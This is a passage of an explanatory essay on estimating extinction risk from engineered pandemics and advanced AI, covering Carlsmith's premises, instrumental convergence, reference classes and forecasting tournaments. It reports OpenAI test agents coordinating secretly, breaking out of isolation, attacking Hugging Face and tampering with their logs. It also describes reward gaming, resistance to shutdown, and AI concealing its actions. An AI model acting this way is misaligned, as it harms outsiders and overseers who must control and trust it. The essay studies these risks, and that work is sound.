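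High estimates of biological risk depend heavily on this step. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* cites Ord's estimate of a 3% chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. If research caused pandemics at the highest rate that Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider, 0.8% a year, nearly 4% of those pandemics would have to end in catastrophe to produce Ord's figure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed 0.01%. Anyone who accepts Ord's estimate must therefore expect engineered pandemics to be far deadlier or much more common than they assumed, or both.

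In his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes high estimates like this one. He argues that their defenders have published too little evidence to support them, and stresses how hard it would be for any disease to kill everyone, including people in isolated places.

A common reply is that a detailed public case would be dangerous because it could teach attackers what to do. That is a good reason not to publish the details, but outsiders then cannot check the estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also give several reasons for concern that don't depend on secret information. Some diseases kill almost everyone who goes untreated and others reach nearly every community, so each of the worst properties is possible separately, although no known disease combines them all. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, but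 lacked the ability to do so. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to build a weapon that could end humanity.

They add that uncertainty should not reassure us, because a very low estimate may rest on a mistake, as Ord and colleagues argued about particle accelerators. That is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 1 in 625,000 per century, but it does not show that the risk is close to 3%.

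## Advanced AI odds from arguments, models and observed behaviour

Almost every step in an estimate of extinction risk from advanced AI lacks data. Researchers therefore set out an argument for how a catastrophe could happen, give each step a subjective probability and multiply these probabilities. Some also look for loosely similar events in history. Since 2025 they have been able to compare parts of the argument, though not the final step of human extinction, with the behaviour of real AI systems.

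### The core argument

People may soon build machines that are better than humans at planning, science and persuasion. Some of those machines may have goals that differ from what people want. If so, people may be unable to stop them.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom gave this argument its classic form. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a superintelligent machine might kill people without hating them, because it had another use for their atoms. In 2012 Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind. He also argued that some things are useful for almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to cure cancer would both get further with more computers, and neither could finish if someone switched it off. Both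 would therefore have a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown.

Modern AI systems could acquire the wrong goals because developers reward behaviour that scores well in training rather than writing the goals in by hand, and often cannot tell why a system behaves as it does. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts the overall argument but describes two small systems in which training went wrong. In one simulation, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys ignored the chests and kept collecting keys when keys were plentiful, because the goal it had learned matched the intended one only under training conditions.

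Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, defend the most pessimistic version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They hold that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. They compare training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy. They also argue that people can expect a superintelligence to win without knowing how, just as an amateur can expect to lose to a chess program without foreseeing its moves. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is a little less absolute, and calls the likelihood of extinction on the present course "unacceptably high".

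### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned the argument into a chain of premises with a number for each. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded work on AI risk. He did not assume a sudden leap in AI abilities or a single machine that takes over the world. His argument concerns AI systems with three properties:

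- they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion
- they make plans and carry them out
- they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans

The premises below all refer to such systems and to the period up to 2070.

| Premise | A main reason for doubt | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build them at an affordable cost | Progress may be too slow | 65% | 65% |
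| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | Simpler, specialised tools may do the same work | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones will be much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | Training and testing may remove most of the problem | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some will seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | Smaller incidents may prompt people to act in time | 65% | 14% |
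| 5. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | People may still regain control | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | The machines might create a good future | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, which is why the probabilities can be multiplied. The 40% for the fifth premise, for example, is the chance that humanity loses power in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. In today's world the chance would be much lower.

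Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and thought he might add a percentage point or two for disasters that bypass one of the premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% but did not update the report's figures for the six premises.

The 5% is an estimate of existential risk rather than extinction risk, because people could permanently lose power and still be alive. Carlsmith compares this with the position of chimpanzees, whose future depends largely on what humans do. He warns against relying too heavily on the comparison, because people can shape the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees had no control over how humans evolved.

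### How far the premises can move the answer

Small disagreements about each premise become large disagreements about the total. Someone who gives all six premises 90% gets

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

and someone who gives them all 50% gets

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's figures, with the last capped at 100%, raises the total from 5% to about 13%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.6%. Few people could confidently say whether their belief in a premise is 40% or 50%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

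Some critics think long chains of this kind make a risk look too small. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal recalls that in 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the campaign into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which is the 1.6% calculation above. Trump won, and although one result can't refute a 2% forecast, Silver later acknowledged that his had been far too low. The likely mistake was treating the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives one has shown strengths that will help in the next.

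The premises about AI may be linked in the same way. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, three premises each have a 90% chance of being true, and if it is not, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each premise has a 50% chance, so careless multiplication gives 12.5%. The correct answer is nearly three times as high:

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

Carlsmith's percentages are conditional, so in principle they already allow for links between the premises. But he admits that people may find it hard to fully accept one premise before judging the next. He also accepts that they may avoid giving any premise a very high probability, so that each extra premise lowers the overall estimate.

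A related complaint is that the chain lists what must go wrong, when it could equally list what must go right. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's framing may bias readers towards low estimates, and mentions a similar objection from Soares. If survival needed six separate successes, each with a 90% chance, there would be a 53% chance of survival and a 47% chance of disaster. The choice between the lists depends on whether disaster or safety is the default outcome, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

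A reader of Carlsmith's forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, objected that its 5% risk estimate seemed far too confident, since it implies a 95% chance that no such disaster will happen by 2070. But ignorance alone does not justify a high estimate. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes puts the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because anything lower would feel overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

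The opposite worry is that the chain makes guesses look like measurements. Carlsmith's six probabilities are judgements, not observed frequencies, and errors in them multiply. If each were 1.5 times too high, their product would be about 11 times too high. titotal accepts that splitting a forecast into steps can be useful, but thinks existential risks are so uncertain that the resulting estimates confuse more than they inform.

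Carlsmith shares some of these doubts. He suspects that such specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and he notes that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are already worried about it. He answers critics of long chains of premises by arguing that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to happen. A shorter version of his argument, with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, also comes to about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he had already reached about 5% using six premises.

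The decomposition is more useful for locating a disagreement. Two people who put the total risk at 1% and 40% may agree about how fast AI will improve and disagree only about whether people would contain a system that misbehaved. They can then look for evidence about containment.

### Looking for similar events

Another approach is to find a reference class for advanced AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes for superhuman "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people across most kinds of mental work. The table gives his figures for a 50-year period. In the averages, he gave less weight to comparisons he found less convincing.

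| Reference class | What the figure measures | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Close to 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
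| Other alleged extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

He got priors for human extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. He describes the work as rough, and it has some errors. For example, a second average he reports for current AI systems is higher than the highest figure in that class.

Even within one class, the answer depends on how he counts. No earlier invention has wiped out humanity, so the estimate for inventions comes from the length of the safe record and the prior. With the prior he chose, a record of n harmless inventions gives a chance of

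0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

for the next one. A record of 81 inventions gives 0.61%, which is his lowest figure. Grouping the same inventions into seven broad categories gives 6.25%, close to his highest. Another common prior, which treats every possible rate as equally likely at the start, would roughly double both numbers.

The reference classes also differ in how closely they resemble advanced AI. Humans drove many large animals to extinction, but those animals did not control the process that produced humans. Asteroids don't make plans, so they may be a poor guide to machines that do. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk, as titotal points out, but that estimate would describe today's technology rather than the future systems people fear.

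Freitas-Groff defends these comparisons against sceptics, who sometimes dismiss them as "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. He argues that they at least show what a person must believe to reach a high or low estimate. Someone who expects AI to treat people as people have treated other animals should worry far more than someone who thinks of it as one more invention. He also found little support for putting the risk above 50%.

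Freitas-Groff's priors for AI taking control of resources that humans now hold are much higher, from 5% to 60%. He does not assume this would be bad, since machines could use those resources in ways that increase human potential. In most of his comparisons, a newcomer takes over a great deal without destroying everyone who was there before.

### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

Carlsmith's first premise is the easiest to compare with observations. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A later correction lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned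 that results above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long.

Most of METR's tasks involve software and have a clear measure of success. A system that succeeds at them half the time may still do badly at running a business or persuading a hostile official. The measurements therefore show rapid progress in one kind of work, but not that any current system has all three properties in Carlsmith's argument.

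Evidence from inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how far AI systems have taken over the research that produces their successors. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026 and did 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision. These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to rate the work. Chan and colleagues add that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

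The same facts support the second premise, about incentives. Companies already find it profitable to let AI systems plan and carry out long tasks, and Chan and colleagues write that the leading ones are trying to automate AI research itself. But even certainty about the first two premises would not make catastrophe likely on Carlsmith's other numbers:

1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%

So progress in AI abilities, however fast, could only about double his original estimate unless it also changed the later premises.

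The most discussed evidence on the third premise, about how hard it is to build systems that do not seek power, came in July 2026. OpenAI had given computer-security tests to about 1,200 of its agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

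Carlsmith had predicted this kind of event in 2021. He wrote that early systems might lie, break out of contained environments or gain unauthorised access to resources, and he called such incidents "warning shots". However, he expected a good number of them whether or not a catastrophe followed, which limits how much any one of them can show. Suppose an incident like this were twice as likely if the third premise is true as if it is false. Bayes's rule would then raise the premise from 40% to 57%:

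(0.40 × 2) ÷ (0.40 × 2 + 0.60 × 1) ≈ 57%

With the first two premises taken as certain, the total would rise from 9.9% to about 14%. If the incident were only 1.1 times as likely in a world where AI is hard to control as in one where it is easy, the premise's probability would rise to 42%. Nobody knows the right ratio, because nobody can compare many worlds of each kind.

METR investigated the incident and concluded in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test scored them. They resembled the agent with the bucket on its head, but were far more capable. The incident is good evidence that a capable system may break rules and attack outsiders while pursuing a narrow aim, but much weaker evidence that such systems want lasting power over people.

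The incident also caused far less than the trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise. People discovered it and responded, as those who expect humanity to correct its mistakes would predict. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July and the company discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so a leading AI company needed a week to trace an attack by its own systems. Such a warning can raise the risk estimate because it suggests that AI is hard to control, but it can also lower the estimate because it may lead people to prevent something worse. Carlsmith doubts that warnings will be enough, because developers may train a system to hide its bad behaviour rather than stop it, and competition may tempt some of them to take risks that others refuse.

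Chan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on the fifth premise, about whether people could regain control. If AI systems do all the research that improves AI, progress might speed up so much that people have no time to correct their mistakes. Whether it does depends largely on a number called r, which compares how fast the automated workforce grows with how fast improvements become harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. An analysis of three areas of AI research gave central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it is now within about a year and a half of full automation.

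They stress that many obstacles could slow or prevent an explosion. Researchers need computers to run experiments, and the limited data suggest that no explosion would occur if those experiments had to grow in step with the largest AI systems. Training a new system can take three months or more. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and no one has measured how much these would slow the rest. An explosion would make Carlsmith's fifth premise more likely, though his argument does not depend on one.

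Observation has so far provided little evidence about what happens after people lose control of AI. Chan and colleagues mention human extinction as an extreme possibility but don't estimate its probability or describe how it would happen.

### Would a machine want that much power?

Thorstad argues that instrumental convergence has not been shown in a form strong enough to support the argument. He separates three claims:

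- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its own.

The first claim is easy to accept, but the argument needs the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people want some money, few would harm others badly to get it, and very few want to rule the world. The third claim requires evidence that machines would care so little about everything else that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

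Thorstad accepts the common reply that developers will probably fail to give machines exactly the right values, but thinks the wrong values would not necessarily lead to catastrophe. A machine that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would have the wrong values but be harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a machine would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed everything people stand to lose.

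The documented failures of training mostly come from very simple systems, and Thorstad doubts that they would carry over to machines that understand human morality. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available. It refused and explained why the plan would be wrong. Thorstad expects more capable systems with broader training to make fewer such mistakes.

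Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most agents would seek power. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, relies on counting possible goals. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among four others. If its favourite outcome were picked at random, it would prefer to shut down only one time in five. The more outcomes an agent can reach by staying on, the larger the share of possible goals that favour staying on.

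Thorstad's first objection is that training does not pick goals at random. A person might help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of the four options are crimes, but this does not make most people likely to commit one. His second objection uses an imaginary place called Dreamland, which agents can enter but never leave and which contains a huge number of harmless activities, such as counting sheep. By Turner's method, most agents would prefer to go there, so developers could make them safe by telling them about it. If that sounds absurd because an intelligent agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same, then the number of options is a poor guide to what an agent will choose, including whether it would resist being shut down.

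These objections considerably weaken the claim that power-seeking follows from intelligence alone. They weaken Carlsmith's argument less, because it requires only that some of the systems in use seek power on a large scale, not that a wide range of possible systems would. Thorstad would still ask for evidence that developers will build and release even a few systems with such extreme goals.

Thorstad's test with GPT-4o is also weak evidence, since a system can know what people consider right without acting on it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. If it became more intelligent, it might understand that players normally try to win, but it would not start trying to win itself. A deceptive system would also give the same reassuring answers as a safe one. Thorstad's paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack shows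 that capable systems can do serious harm in pursuit of a narrow goal, but not that they would sacrifice humanity for one.

### Could it kill everyone?

As with asteroids and pandemics, an extinction estimate must also include the chance that nobody survives. If a permanent loss of control had a one in ten chance of leaving no survivors, Carlsmith's original 5% estimate would become a 0.5% chance of extinction. If that chance were one in a thousand, the result would be 0.005%.

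Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined this step in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they did not ask whether AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat of extinction, because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for ways to prove themselves wrong:

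- **Nuclear war.** Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and cold would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone, but AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
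- **Heating the planet.** Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable. A few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could, if AI managed to have them produced without anyone stopping it.

RAND's researchers found two ways AI might cause human extinction, both extremely difficult. They concluded that AI would have to meet four conditions: adopt extinction as an objective, control the necessary physical systems, both persuade people to help and conceal its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build a system that meets all four, perhaps by accident, but he does not estimate how likely that is.

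The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that taking control would be harder than killing people afterwards. A machine with secure control of the world could order some people to kill others, or have them make weapons under a false pretext. It would not have to hurry, because it could stay in power for a very long time. On this view, isolated communities would delay extinction but not prevent it.

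That reply weakens RAND's case if machines take complete and permanent control, but partial or unstable control would leave many of the obstacles in place. The reply also doesn't explain why a machine would kill everyone. Carlsmith suggests that a machine might harm people because they threaten its plans or compete with it for resources. People would pose less of a threat as its control became more secure, so competition would become the more important reason. Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device would kill everyone by using up what they need to live, even though extinction was not its objective. RAND did not study that route. It would require a machine to want nearly everything on Earth and place almost no value on leaving people a share. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that such extreme goals are likely.

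## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Carlsmith's 5% was one person's judgement. Surveys and forecasting tournaments collect such judgements from many people and usually report the median, or middle answer. Pooling can offset guesses that are too high with guesses that are too low, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. An informal survey asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these medians:

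| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
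| Any cause | | | 19% |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie later used the 2% figure for an engineered pandemic as their highest estimate. For a natural pandemic, the median probability of a million deaths is 1,200 times that of extinction. For AI, the median probabilities of a billion deaths and of extinction are the same, so participants apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone.

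The total roughly fits the rows. Nuclear wars also count under all wars, so that row has to come out. If the other seven dangers are independent, the chance that at least one of them ends humanity is

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997 ≈ 15.6%

A total of 19% leaves about 4% for everything else. Medians from separate questions don't have to add up this neatly, but the participants' answers were at least not wildly inconsistent.

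Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, although some people may have left a box blank to mean zero. For example, if five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 8% and 10% and another five leave the box blank, the median of the written answers is 5%. If every blank meant zero, the median of all ten is 0.5%.

They also expected several biases. People tend to give a higher total estimate when someone breaks a danger down into specific causes, and to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. The respondents had all come to Oxford for four days of discussion about how civilisation might end.

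### What became of nanotechnology

In a 2008 survey, the median estimate for extinction was the same for nanotechnology and AI, but participants worried more about nanotechnology causing smaller disasters. Bostrom had ranked nanotechnology weapons first in 2002. In his 2020 list, Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and included no separate entry for nanotechnology. In 2022, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* invited people to forecast threats to humanity, with a focus on AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war.

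The nanotechnology estimates make the 2008 survey harder to rely on. Without those two rows, the combined risk above falls from 15.6% to 10.7%, so nearly a third of it came from machines that nobody had built and that later lists hardly mention. The respondents were well informed by the standards of the field, but they had no more data for their 5% estimate for AI than for their nanotechnology estimates.

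The decline does not show that the 5% estimate was wrong. Researchers can drop a danger from a list because they have moved on to another subject, not only because they have learned something about it. The question runs to 2100, and a 5% risk spread evenly over 92 years is only about 1% by 2026, so the absence of a disaster so far is hardly evidence against the estimate. Nobody has demonstrated a self-replicating weapon or settled whether one is possible.

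The feared nanomachines have not appeared, which is a good reason to lower an estimate that depends on their arrival. AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, so worry about it may not fade in the same way. The comparison between the two is more useful for the later steps of the argument, because in 2008 nobody had observed how self-replicating weapons or superintelligent machines would behave.

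### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The most careful attempt to improve on such surveys was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute organised it with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose long study of forecasting gave superforecasters their name. The organisers recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages:

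1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. They debated again, and everyone submitted new forecasts.

Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this. They debated 59 questions, or 172 on the institute's later count.

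Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, which is also the flaw in the bets Bostrom mentioned. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the results, the organisers instead paid for arguments that persuaded other participants and for accurate forecasts of smaller events that might come first, such as a limited nuclear exchange. They also paid participants for correctly predicting each other's forecasts, a method known as reciprocal scoring. If careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth, the best way to predict other careful people's forecasts is to work out the truth yourself.

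The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so it included some disasters from which the species might recover. The table gives the medians. In the last three rows, the experts are AI specialists.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
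| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Individual estimates differed much more than the medians did. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters who gave nonzero estimates, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest.

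The main tournament cannot show how people would have ranked the extinction risk from AI against that from disease. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* notes that the tournament had no questions about extinction from pathogens because its funders worried that the discussion might spread dangerous information.

### Why so few people changed their minds

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. This is surprising because people who reason well and share evidence should usually move closer to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when they would not learn the outcome soon enough to be embarrassed by it. The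 people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he interacted with only a fraction of the participants. He thought 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly and would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might overtake people. Others recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates they knew only by username. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

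The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) with a smaller group, 22 people who disagreed about AI and had much more time to spend on that one subject. The worried participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. By the end they understood each other's arguments well but had hardly changed their estimates, so poor discussion cannot fully explain the disagreement.

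The two groups agreed on more than those figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of mental work. When asked about the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction and the loss of at least half the population, while the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such outcomes might occur.

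The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides' estimates closer together. It asked participants how they would change their estimates if, for example, independent testers found that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this finding would raise their estimate about tenfold, to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance of happening. Even the best question would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average, so if participants correctly predicted how they would respond, a few more years of evidence will not settle the disagreement.

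### Checking the short-range forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares forecasts on 38 questions with what happened. Four of the questions were about AI. Three of these concerned scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

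| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Reading test (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. If the four results were independent, the probabilities in each column could be multiplied, and together the results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one:

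(0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086) ÷ (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023) ≈ 65

The four results are not independent, because a person who expected slow progress would get all four wrong for the same reason. Together they count for little more than one result, and any one of them favours the experts by between two and four to one.

The experts did worse on green technology. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts may simply have expected fast progress everywhere, which was more accurate for AI than for hydrogen.

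Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the existing trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual one, which gives some support for pooling forecasts on questions of this kind.

Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions did not show who was right about extinction, because its correlations with their estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero. Even if the superforecasters misjudged AI, the technology that matters most here, correcting that mistake might not change their estimates of extinction risk much. When they were asked in a survey after the tournament to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the probability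 of extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the AI experts' figure. They also doubted the later steps from artificial general intelligence to extinction.

More tournament results are due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys 339 specialists from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy roughly once a month. Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether their views change as AI does, which one tournament could not. The surveys will produce a track record on near-term AI progress much sooner than one on disasters.

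### Can a track record expose an exaggerated risk?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no track record could show whose extinction estimates deserve trust. They also argue that AI risk lacks both a suitable reference class and a reliable theory, but their argument about track records does not depend on those claims.

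Two scoring rules are common. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and higher is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. Suppose an event has a one in a million chance and does not happen. A forecaster who said 1% was 10,000 times too high, but does worse than one who gave the right odds by only about 0.01 on the log score and 0.0001 on the Brier score.

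Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. The true chances of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always knows the true chance. G knows it too but never goes below 1%, so G answers 1% whenever the true chance is lower. To find out how many forecasts it would take to show that F is better, they reason as follows:

1. F and G use different rules only for events with a chance below 1%, which make up one event in 100.
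2. On those events, F's average lead is of the order of 0.01 on the log score and 0.01² on the Brier score. Spread over all events, that becomes 0.01² and 0.01³, or 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶.
3. Luck also affects the scores, with a variance of about 0.1 per forecast. Over N forecasts, the average score therefore has a standard error of about √(0.1 ÷ N).
4. The standard error has to be well below F's lead, so N must be of the order of 1 ÷ (lead)².

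That comes to about a hundred million forecasts with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score, more than anyone could ever collect.

These figures assume that F and G forecast different events, which makes the task much harder than necessary because one of them may do better just by getting easier questions. In a tournament, everyone can answer the same questions. F and G then give the same forecast and get the same score whenever the true chance is 1% or more, so luck on those questions cancels out and only the rarer events can separate their scores.

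Suppose F and G both answer 100,000 questions. About 1,000 concern events with a true chance below 1%. The average chance of these is 0.5%, so about five of them happen. On the log score:

- F gains about 0.005 on each of the 995 events that do not happen, or 5 in all
- F loses about 0.5 on each of the five that do, or 2.5 in all
- F therefore leads by about 2.5, with a standard error of about 1.6

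F would come out ahead about 95% of the time. The Brier score needs about as many questions as the log score. With shared questions, the number required is proportional to 1 ÷ 0.01², or 10,000, and 95% confidence multiplies that by about ten, to about 100,000. This is a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the log score and a ten-millionth of their figure for the Brier score.

Someone would need to collect about 1,000 resolved questions on events with a probability below 1%, far more than the 38 questions of all kinds that the 2022 tournament has resolved so far. A member of the institute's staff wrote in 2023 that researchers had hardly studied how people forecast low probabilities.

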